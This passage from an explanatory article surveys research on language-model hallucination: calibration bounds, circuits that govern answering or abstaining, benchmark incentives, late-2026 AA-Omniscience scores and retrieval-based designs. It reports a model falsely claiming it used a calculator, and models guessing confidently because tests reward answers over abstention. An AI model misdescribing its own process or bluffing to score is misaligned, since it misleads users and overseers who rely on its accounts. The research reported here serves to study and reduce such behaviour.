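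The theorem also assumes that questions come up with the same frequencies as in the training data. Users of a chatbot may ask about their own relatives and employers far more often than web pages mention them, so the share of questions with unseen answers could be much higher than the singleton rate suggests. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when this assumption fails.

None of these departures stops a base model from guessing, and most make the problem worse. A model that is not calibrated, however, can escape the bound entirely. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays illustrate the theorem but are not an instance of it, because the model had been through post-training, which can change calibration, and its prompt gave it the option of not answering.

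### Experiments with repeated facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on models whose training data they controlled. They began with bigram models, which choose each item using only the one before it. Each fact was a list from a film database, giving an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They raised the singleton rate from 0 to 100 per cent by changing how often facts were repeated, and the share of generated lists that were false rose steadily from about 0 to about 50 per cent.

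The direction agrees with the theory, but the slope is about a half rather than one. Miscalibration explains the difference, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns say that the coefficients varied a lot with the type of model and data, so they draw conclusions only about the direction of the effects.

They then raised miscalibration on purpose by repeating a small part of the training data. In some of the bigram models, giving extra weight to 312 of 5,000 examples halved the rate of false statements. They also fine-tuned four older language models on invented biographies. When the singleton rate was about 28 per cent, repeating 5 per cent of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut T5-small's rate of false statements by roughly 40 per cent and raised its miscalibration, as the theory requires.

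This is good evidence for the trade-off but a doubtful remedy. The researchers measured false statements in text that the models generated freely, and a model can improve on that measure by writing more often about the people it knows best. When they asked about particular people, accuracy stayed roughly the same after the repetition, while the model trained without it kept improving. The repetition seems to have had more effect on which people T5-small wrote about than on what it knew.

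The method also worked less well for GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots. Repetition at the end of training increased hallucination, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8 to 10 per cent. Miao and Kearns suggest that differences in attention could explain the reversal, but the theorem, which ignores architecture, doesn't predict it. All the language models were small, and they learned the facts in fine-tuning instead of pretraining. Nobody has yet measured the singleton rate of a web-scale training set and compared it with the errors of the base model trained on it. (Kalai and Vempala reviewed the study for the journal that published it.)

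### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to take the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to mean that language models will always hallucinate, a claim some researchers have made. Kalai and colleagues go further and describe a model that never hallucinates. It uses a calculator and a database of questions and answers to work out 3 + 8 or give the chemical symbol for gold, and it responds "I don't know" to everything it can't look up or calculate.

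In the example of the 1,000 people, suppose that such a model states the 500 birthdays it has learned and declines to give the rest. Its classifier is no better than before, because it still can't recognise the other 500 valid dates. But half of the model's output now consists of abstentions, which never occurred in the training text, so δ has risen from 0 to 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 takes the lower bound below zero. By abstaining, the model gives fewer false answers but predicts text less accurately.

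Kalai and colleagues therefore write in the *Nature* version that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Here "calibrated" means matching the frequencies of web text. The word also commonly means judging accurately how likely one's own answers are to be right, which a model needs to do to abstain at the right times. A model can do this even if it departs from the frequencies of web text.

The database with a calculator refutes a claim about every possible model. It is less reassuring about useful models, since it answers only a fixed list of questions and can't write an original paragraph. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine what happens when a model goes beyond its training data. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement that is not in its training data.

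They started from a weakness in Kalai and Vempala's work. One version of the older bound assumes only that true statements are rare and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It subtracts a term that grows with the number of training examples. With a million unseen statements for every fact, and at 99 per cent confidence, that term reaches 1 after about 10,000 examples. The bound then no longer implies any hallucination, so someone could conclude that enough data might eliminate it. Kalai and Vempala had closed this gap by also assuming that all unseen statements are, on average, equally common.

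Das and Srivastava manage without that extra assumption. If there are K facts and U unseen statements, then with probability 1 − c,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(cU))

With a million unseen statements per fact and 99 per cent confidence (c = 0.01), the factor in brackets is 0.9999, so practically everything new that the model generates is false. This is because a model that cannot tell unseen truths from unseen falsehoods can either spread its probability widely, which puts nearly all of it on falsehoods, or concentrate it on a few statements, which are almost certainly false. Neither calibration nor the amount of training data appears in the formula.

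The result is weaker in Kalai and Vempala's terms. For a calibrated model, the new bound starts from the share of probability belonging to facts missing from the data, divided by K + 1. If that share is a fifth and there are a million facts, the result is 0.2 in a million, before any subtractions. The new bound shows that a model can't escape errors just because the older bound is empty, but it doesn't help predict how often a model will err.

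Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model also stops making new claims. A model that declines to answer meets this condition, because it can repeat "I don't know" without asserting anything new about the world. The result does not apply to arithmetic, where models correctly add numbers that no web page has added. Das and Srivastava exclude such cases by assuming that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, whereas someone who has learned how to compare numbers can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen it written down. When statements follow from a procedure, new output can be reliably true, as Claude's 3-SAT algorithm was.

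Their experiment adds little to the mathematics. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and found that the share of new sentences closely tracked the share that judges rejected. But the judges decided only whether a sentence could be a review, so they were checking for incoherent text, which is a different failing from a plausible false date.

The theorems leave open whether a broadly useful model can tell which of its possible statements follow from something it has learned and which are guesses. Kalai and Vempala thought this conceivable because a person can make up a new true inequality but knows not to make up a book title. They also point to evidence that models carry some signal of when they are hallucinating. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for acting on that signal by declining to answer. Post-training can, although most benchmarks discourage declining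 by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer.

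## How a model comes to answer or to say it does not know

The lower bound for base models does not apply to a chatbot that declines when it lacks an answer, and most chatbots decline at least some of the time. A missing fact therefore produces a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. Some researchers have looked inside models for the components that lead them to answer or decline, and others have studied the training and tests that reward answering or declining.

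### Familiar names

In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, that traced how internal features lead to particular outputs. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a city or a type of request. The researchers found that the model declines by default, because an ordinary question activates features that favour a response such as "I don't have enough information". If the question names something the model recognises, other features suppress the ones that favour declining, and the model answers.

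Claude could name Michael Jordan's sport but declined to do so for Michael Batkin, whose name it did not recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, Claude responded that Batkin plays chess.

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact it is asked for. When the researchers asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer.

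Models should therefore be most likely to give false answers about moderately well-known people and things. A model has the facts about very famous ones and declines to answer questions about those it has never encountered. This could help explain why the models in Li's study of obscure facts gave so many false founding years, since they could often identify an institution without knowing when it opened.

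Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a similar mechanism in the small open model Gemma 2 2B. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into features. Some features indicated whether a person or thing was familiar to the model. By strengthening these features, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about familiar people and things, or invent details about unfamiliar ones.

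The autoencoders learned their features from the base model, but the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. This suggests that the model learned to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones during pretraining, and that post-training connected this ability to refusing. The features also disrupted the attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

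These experiments show that recognition can cause a model to answer or decline, but they don't measure how many hallucinations it accounts for. Some falsehoods don't seem to involve a familiar name. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match, and ChatGPT and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer.

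### Components that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the components that determine whether a model answers an unanswerable question. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. The unanswerable questions came from three sets. Those in the first had no definite answer, those in the second asked about passages that did not contain the answer, and those in the third needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

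Before a model writes anything, it gives every possible first token a score. Nguyen and colleagues listed the tokens that begin phrases such as "I don't know" and defined a margin:

Δ = highest score of any other token − highest score of a token that begins an abstention

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign correctly predicted whether the model would answer in 97.6 per cent of cases. On average, a randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Before they wrote a word, the models therefore had some information about which questions they could answer. However, the margin was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

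To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and feed-forward network. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. In one run they also pushed every gate to open, and in another they pushed every gate to close. If a gate stayed closed in the first run, its component favoured abstaining. If it stayed open in the second, its component favoured answering. In a typical model, about 5 per cent of components fell into one of these two groups. Those that favoured answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the model's tendency to answer.

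The researchers then multiplied the output of one group or the other by up to three. The table gives averages across the ten models.

| Components strengthened | False answers to unanswerable questions | Wrong abstentions on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Those that favour abstaining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Those that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |

Strengthening the abstaining components cut false answers by a third but raised wrong abstentions by almost as many percentage points. The models abstained more often without getting better at distinguishing the questions they could answer from those they could not. Even when the researchers multiplied these components' output by a thousand, the models gave some false answers.

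Training a small classifier on the components' activity worked better. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. The components therefore contain information that the model doesn't fully use. Most of the gain came from answering more of the answerable questions, with wrong abstentions falling from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent. The overall accuracy implies that false answers fell much less, to about 25 per cent.

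The division into two groups is also imprecise. When the researchers removed the components that favour answering, the models answered more often, not less. Those components seem both to push the model towards an answer and to help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

The result also looks like the reverse of Anthropic's, since Claude declines by default and these models first build up a tendency to answer. The two studies differ in their models, post-training and questions. Recognising a name is little help when a passage leaves out needed information. Nguyen and colleagues also exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, so their circuit may not be what fails when someone asks for a birthday that is on record but that the model never learned.

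### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Post-training may teach a model to decline questions about things it does not recognize, but it can also weaken that tendency. In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on questions and answers, some containing facts it had not learned in pretraining. The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, it gave more false answers to other questions. Kalai and colleagues note that hallucination fell at first and rose only later, which suggests that developers could avoid some of the harm by stopping early.

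One likely explanation is that each unfamiliar fine-tuning example rewards the model for giving a specific answer that its parameters don't support. The model may learn that fact, but it may also learn to answer questions whether or not it has stored the relevant facts. *Knowing but Not Saying* suggests that fine-tuning may also make existing facts harder to recall.

Developers can instead train a model to admit uncertainty about questions it can't answer. A method called R-Tuning estimates which facts a model has, then builds training examples based on that estimate. The right response depends on the model as well as the question, because an example that correctly trains a small model to say it doesn't know could train a larger one to withhold a fact it has.

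### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine use this kind of scoring. The other, WildBench, uses a second model to grade answers out of ten. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or 6.

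Companies use such scores to choose training methods and model versions, so the scores can influence behaviour even if nobody uses them as a training reward. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced a test that penalises wrong answers, also suggests that accuracy-based tests are a likely reason models remain unreliable. Neither paper measures how much of the problem the tests cause. A company can choose to reward abstention despite the leaderboards, as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini shows.

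Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). An answer then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, while one with a 70 per cent chance would lose 0.2. (The 2025 version of the paper prints a penalty of 2, which would put the threshold at two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.)

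Exams have long penalized wrong answers. Telling the model the penalty is a newer idea, meant to let it guess when a mistake would be harmless and hold back when one would be serious. But users rarely state a penalty, so a model that does well on such a test may still misjudge whether to guess on an ordinary question.

Kalai and colleagues tested the incentives on four models in February 2026, using the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They had each model answer each question twice, check whether the answers agreed, and abstain if they did not. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from their published scores.

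| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the false answers from three of the models and a third from the other. But every model also got fewer questions right, so a company that judged the check by accuracy alone would reject it.

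When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the check improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 when the penalty was one point. But the models did not adjust nearly enough to larger penalties. When the stated penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

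It is harder to train a model to make this judgement by itself. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, using reinforcement learning with penalties for wrong answers. They tried four variants, and none of the changes they compared produced a consistent gain. But each run used only 504 questions, so the result is weak evidence of what a large company could achieve.

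It worked better to leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate adapter to estimate whether a proposed answer was right. With the adapter, the system answered 30.9 per cent of TriviaQA questions, compared with 20.2 per cent when it relied on the original model's own estimate, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 23.0 to 14.5 per cent. As a share of all questions, wrong answers stayed at about 4.5 per cent while right answers rose from about 16 to 26 per cent. What the adapter had learned did not carry over well enough to a different set of questions, NQ-Open, where it scored worse than a system that always abstains.

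### Whether false answers are guesses

Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten argues in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) that models produce falsehoods for the same reason students guess in exams. A student who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question may as well fill in C. Few students would invent a whole essay about the cotton gin, because the tiny chance of being right isn't worth the embarrassment, but a model faces no such embarrassment in training. In Alexander's account, a model starts out hallucinating all the time, and post-training reduces this until the company finds the rate acceptable.

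This agrees with the proof about base models and with the argument about scoring. However, Alexander's statement that pretraining doesn't punish wrong guesses is too simple, because a confident wrong guess produces a high training loss. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays has a loss of about 5.9, but one that puts 99 per cent on a single wrong date and spreads the rest evenly has a loss of about 10.5. Pretraining therefore favours spreading probability over the possible dates. The model makes a definite false statement only when it has to output a single date, and the output doesn't show how little probability that date had.

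Alexander also makes a stronger claim, that the model registers how unlikely its answer is to be right. He cites evidence that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates. He originally planned to call the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations" but dropped the title because the model is not hiding a better answer. The deception features are weak evidence by themselves, because researchers name a feature after the texts in which it is active, and a feature that is active in lies might also be active in fiction or other invented text.

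An experiment with GPT-5-mini gives better evidence that models can tell when they are guessing. Kalai and colleagues ran the model on SimpleQA twice, once with the ordinary questions and once with an instruction to make its best guess if unsure.

| | Ordinary questions | Told to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 1.5% |

On the ordinary questions, 43 per cent of the answers the model gave were right. With the instruction, it answered a further 62 per cent or so of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed about the same, fewer than one in ten of the added answers were right. The model had therefore mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. Both runs used the same parameters, so the nearly fourfold rise in false answers came entirely from the instruction.

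When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a calculation inside the model and concluded that it was probably guessing, though they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

But other false answers show no sign that the model doubted them. In the case of Karpathy's paper, the features for a known answer were active, so the signal that should have stopped the answer was wrong. Qwen2.5 answered "isolationism" 21 times out of 21 when the right word was "unilateralism", so a check for agreement between answers would have accepted the mistake. The negative scores at high penalties suggest that models are often too confident in their answers. So do results from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on which models also state their confidence.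 In mid-2025, most models had calibration errors above 70 per cent on it.

"Shameless guess" therefore describes many hallucinations well, but not all of them. If a model already has a usable signal that it is guessing, better incentives can teach it to act on that signal. If the signal is wrong, training must first improve it, or the model needs a way to check the fact.

### False answers in late 2026

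The most useful current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test covers business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining to answer. This amounts to adding one point for a right answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above a half.

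The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often, among the questions a model did not get right, it gave a false answer instead of declining or answering in part. A model that gets 90 per cent of questions right and answers the other 10 per cent falsely has a hallucination rate of 100 per cent, although only 10 per cent of its answers are false.

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Anthropic's models did well because they gave fewer false answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well because they got more questions right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed mainly to its accuracy. The model answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent.

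Scores have since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 got 79 per cent of answers right and had a net score of 67, so it got about 12 per cent wrong. The table compares it with earlier models. The percentages wrong are calculated from the net scores, and the last column from both.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Share of missed questions answered falsely |
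|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Version 1.1, released in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it. This makes Fable 5.2's results more impressive than they look in a direct comparison. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain these results, because scores on the public and private questions were almost the same across 86 models.

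For Claude, false answers fell mainly because the model got more questions right. Fable 5.1 did not answer 33 per cent of the questions correctly, and for Fable 5.2 the figure was 21 per cent. If Fable 5.2 had given false answers to 73 per cent of those questions, as Fable 5.1 did, about 15 per cent of all its answers would have been false. More right answers therefore account for about 9 points of the 12-point fall, and more abstention for the other 3. Calculating the effect of abstention first gives it a somewhat larger share, but still less than half. But more right answers don't always mean fewer false ones. In Artificial Analysis' figures, Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 but also gave slightly more false answers.

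Google's models improved in a different way, mainly by declining to answer more often. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview a net score of 33. It got at most 56 per cent of the questions right, so it answered at most 23 per cent falsely, compared with 41 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, with hardly any gain in accuracy. On version 1.1, two Gemini 4 models have hallucination rates of 4 per cent. Neither is among the top three for net score, which implies that they got no more than about two thirds of the questions right. If they had attempted the questions they did not get right as often as Gemini 3 Pro did, they would have answered at least 30 per cent of all the questions falsely. They actually answered at most about 4 per cent falsely, and nearly all of that difference comes from declining more often.

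So false answers fell for both reasons, in proportions that vary by company. "Knowing more" describes the gains in accuracy only loosely, because the test can't show whether a model has stored a new fact or become better at recalling an old one. More computation while answering improved Fable 5.2's accuracy only slightly, from 77 per cent at its "high" setting to 79 per cent at its maximum.

A low hallucination rate does not show that a model knows much, either. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on version 1, at 1 per cent, although its 1 billion parameters leave little room for facts. It probably could not answer most of the questions, and it must have declined nearly all of those it could not answer.

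Which model is most reliable depends on how heavily false answers are penalised. If each false answer lost 3 points instead of 1, Fable 5.2's score would fall from 67 to about 43. A Gemini 4 model with a 4 per cent hallucination rate would then score higher if it answered only half the questions correctly.

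## Models built to learn procedures first or to look facts up

Removing memorised text from a trained model left its open-book answers largely intact but damaged its arithmetic. Some researchers instead try to keep facts and procedures separate during training. They either train the model on procedures before any facts, or give it somewhere to look facts up so that it can store fewer of them in its general weights.

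### Practice on data without facts

*Procedural Pretraining* describes models that train on the output of simple algorithms before they read ordinary text. The sequences follow rules but have no subject matter:

| Task | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | ( [ { } ] ) | Close the most recently opened bracket first |
| Set | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | Remove duplicates |
| Sort | 3 1 2 → 1 2 3 | Put the numbers in order |
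| Union | 1 2 and 2 3 → 1 2 3 | Combine two lists without duplicates |
| Stack | 1 2 3 P → 2 1 | Pile up the numbers, remove the top one at P, then list the rest from the top |

To close brackets correctly, a model has to find the last one that is still open, which may be many tokens back.

The first experiments used tiny networks with two layers. In a test of context recall, a network reads 30 markers, each followed by a value. It then reads one of the markers again and has to output the matching value. Networks trained only on this task got about 10 per cent right, while those first trained on balanced brackets got 98 per cent with the same amount of practice on the task. Shuffling the tokens within each procedural sequence removed the benefit, so it must have come from the structure of the data.

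Practice that helped with one task could hurt performance on another. Practice at removing duplicates lowered accuracy from 76.4 to 44.6 per cent at adding ten-digit numbers written backwards, while practice on a cellular automaton, a row of on-off cells that a fixed rule updates, raised it to 91.0. The results also depended on which parts of the network the researchers kept. After the duplicate-removal task, keeping the whole network raised context recall only from 11.3 to 18.9 per cent, but keeping just the attention layers and resetting the rest raised it to 88.9. Apparently, the attention layers had learned something reusable and the other layers had learned something that interfered.

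Procedural data also made later pretraining more efficient. On a collection of web text, a model trained first on 2.1 million procedural tokens needed 55 per cent of the usual 655 million tokens to reach the same loss, so each procedural token replaced about 140 tokens of web text. The model needed 67 per cent of the usual data for code, after 2.1 million procedural tokens, and 86 per cent for mathematics, after 10.4 million. More procedural data was not always better. Larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters, also improved.

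The recall result is good evidence that a model can learn much of the skill of finding something in its context from data that contains no facts. It doesn't show that brackets alone teach the complete skill, because the networks were still trained on the recall task afterwards. It also doesn't show that facts and procedures end up in different parts of the model. For web text, keeping the feed-forward layers helped most, even though many researchers think these layers store facts and the procedural data contained no facts.

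The method also doesn't reduce the number of facts a model is later trained on, because ordinary pretraining follows. The later tests covered language, code and common sense rather than false answers about obscure facts. The longest runs used about 10 billion tokens, compared with 5.5 trillion for Olmo 3, so it is unclear how much of the head start would remain in a full-sized model.

### Search queries in the training text

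Developers usually teach models to search during post-training. In *Search From the Start*, Ponkshe, Je and colleagues (2026) moved this training into pretraining. They trained a small model to mark places in a document where a search could help predict what comes next, and to write a query for each. A keyword search over 134 million web documents then supplied a short result, which they inserted into the text. For example, they might insert a query and its result between "Dante Alighieri was born in" and "May 1265".

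The loss covers the original text and the queries but leaves out the search results. The model therefore learns to write queries and use the results, but isn't directly trained to reproduce them. Memorising facts also lowers the loss less when the model can look them up. For example, if the model gives the right birthday a probability of 1 in 365 without a search result, the loss is 5.9. If it gives the date a probability of 0.9 after reading the result, the loss is about 0.1, and memorising the date would lower it very little.

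The researchers compared these models with ordinary ones that used the same amount of computation. The table gives average percentage scores on eight sets of factual questions, with search results available to every model. The base and fine-tuned models had different prompts and scoring, so scores can be compared fairly only within each pair.

| Parameters | Base: ordinary | Base: search-trained | Fine-tuned: ordinary | Fine-tuned: search-trained |
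|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.5 | 24.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 18.6 | 30.3 | 33.1 | 36.0 |
| 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 39.4 |

Search can substitute for a lot of stored knowledge. The smallest search-trained base model scored slightly higher than SmolLM3-3B, which had about 6,700 times as much pretraining computation but no search. Training with search from the start made less difference once the ordinary models had also been trained to search. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of 3.3-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 and 36.9 per cent when they could search only once and a response counted as correct if it contained the right answer.

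The evidence that the facts moved out of the weights is weak. Tested without search, the largest ordinary base model scored 16.7 per cent and the search-trained one scored 14.6 per cent. But the search-trained model was trained on less original text, 64 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, because search results used up part of its computation. That alone might explain its lower score.

After fine-tuning with search, the gap without search was much wider, at 15.4 per cent against 5.0 per cent. Fine-tuning on about 53,000 conversations seems more likely to have changed how the model answers than to have erased two thirds of what it could recall. The facts may still be in the weights, but the model now relies on search results to answer.

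A smaller experiment came closer to moving information out of the model. The researchers replaced the search results used in training with summaries of the training documents themselves, which always contained the fact being searched for. Without search results, the model trained this way had a perplexity of 10.2 on new documents, compared with 7.6 for an ordinary model, so it had probably stored less. But it also scored lower on general tests, averaging 31.8 per cent compared with 35.1 per cent. With real searches, it answered fewer questions correctly than the model trained on imperfect results. This is a reason to doubt that a model reasons better just because it has less to remember.

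The most direct measure of factual errors is FreshQA, a set of 500 questions, some about recent events. The largest search-trained base model got 28.4 per cent right with search, while its ordinary counterpart got 13.2 per cent without it. After fine-tuning, when both could search, the search-trained model scored 25.4 per cent and the ordinary one 24.2, a difference well within the margin of error. Search reduced errors, but learning to search during pretraining had little or no further effect on this test.

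Adding search queries and results increased the web-text training set from 65 billion to 102 billion tokens. Pretraining on it took about 2,240 GPU-hours across all the models, not counting the work of adding the searches. Keeping only two searches per document would save much of this computation. With total computation held equal, the largest model trained on the two-search version scored 37.9 per cent after fine-tuning, between the scores of the ordinary model and the one trained with all the searches.

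### Giving a model its training text again

A developer can also leave pretraining unchanged and add relevant passages to the prompt when someone asks a question. Singh, Yu and colleagues studied this in *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), using models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters. They set aside up to 20 billion tokens of web text as a searchable store and put the five best-matching passages into the prompt.

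Singh and colleagues first measured the perplexity of the correct answer. If a model has N parameters and D training tokens, and the store has R tokens, the improvement is roughly

C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × ln(1 + ηR/10⁹)

where the other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. On SimpleQA, δ is 0.81. Halving the size of the model, with the same number of training tokens per parameter, therefore increases the improvement by a factor of 2^0.81, or about 1.8. The store did not have to be very large. At one stored token per parameter, the models typically had 91 per cent of the largest improvement the researchers observed.

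Perplexity can improve without reducing errors. If a passage doubles the probability of both the right answer and a wrong answer that was already more likely, perplexity improves but the model still chooses the wrong answer. Retrieval improved accuracy on six multiple-choice tests more for larger and more thoroughly trained models, the opposite of the usual pattern for perplexity. On SimpleQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the share of answers that were not exactly right stayed nearly constant. The study provides little evidence that retrieval reduced errors on these short factual questions. Search could still help with such questions, since the models were small and the store, a sample of general web text, may not have contained many of the answers.

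When the store contained only a model's own training text, models with at least 728 million parameters still got 72 to 92 per cent of the perplexity improvement they got from new text. Much of the useful information in the training text was therefore either missing from the models after pretraining or hard for them to recall. The experiment can't separate these causes, but putting the text in the prompt addresses both.

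Preparing the largest store took about a quarter as much computation as pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model. The store takes up to 84 gigabytes of disk space, about 14 times as much as that model's parameters at two bytes each. Answering a million questions with retrieved passages adds about 2 per cent to the computation used for pretraining.

### A lookup table inside the network

Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, kept the separate memory inside the model. Their component, Engram, is a very large table of number lists that the model learns during pretraining. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two and last three tokens into row numbers, and the model retrieves those rows. It then compares them with its current internal state h:

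α = σ(h · k / √d)

Here k is a key computed from the retrieved rows, d is the length of the lists, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model rescales h and k to a standard size before computing α. It then multiplies the retrieved information by α, so a row that doesn't fit the context has little effect.

Looking up common phrases in a table could save a model work. In one earlier analysis, a model needed six layers to get from the token "Wales" to a representation of Diana, Princess of Wales. A table can supply some of that information almost immediately. Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek tested this by replacing some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model with a table of 5.7 billion parameters. The original model and the one with the table each had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and trained on 262 billion tokens.

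| Test | Without the table | With the table |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA, obscure facts | 19.2% | 19.4% |
| TriviaQA, general trivia | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, science exams | 70.1% | 73.8% |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 28.3% | 30.7% |
| BBH, varied reasoning tasks | 50.9% | 55.9% |

A component designed for memory thus improved reasoning more than recall of obscure facts. Cheng and colleagues explain that the table takes over assembling common phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. The fifth layer of the new model most resembled about the twelfth layer of the old one, which is consistent with this explanation. The small change on PopQA also makes sense if the number of facts a model can store depends on its total parameters, which stayed the same. A larger version, with 12.8 billion more parameters in the table, raised the PopQA score to 21.2 per cent.

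The table couldn't replace the rest of the network. Loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25 per cent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token, and rose when it held much more. The main saving is in hardware, because the row numbers depend only on the text and a computer can therefore fetch the rows in advance from cheaper memory. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed the model by less than 3 per cent.

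These scores count right answers and don't distinguish false answers from refusals, so they can't show whether the table made the model hallucinate less. The table's entries are learned numbers for short strings of tokens, not statements with sources, so a user can't check an answer by reading them.

### The cognitive core

Karpathy would go much further than any of these designs. *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". It would keep strategies for solving problems and look up most facts. He told Patel that a very good model of this kind might need only a billion parameters. *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed a similar "pure-reasoner" a few weeks before he popularised the idea.

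Karpathy argues that models have to be large because they use most of their capacity to compress poor web text. A typical web page in a training set is nothing like a newspaper article, and may be little more than stock symbols or spam. He thinks a much smaller model would be enough if larger models helped prepare better training data. He also thinks people learn general patterns because they are bad at memorising, whereas models can rely on what they have read and then struggle with tasks unlike anything on the web.

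A small core would also take little compute to run. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke asks why a model should compute with weights that store the order of the kings of England when someone wants to find the most important email in their inbox. A core that fitted on a phone could do such jobs constantly and look up facts when necessary.

The evidence for the proposal is mixed. *Procedural Pretraining* supports the idea that some ways of reasoning need no facts, and the looped-model experiment suggests that extra computation can improve reasoning without extra storage. But none of the three attempts to supply facts separately produced a model that both stored far fewer facts and reasoned better.

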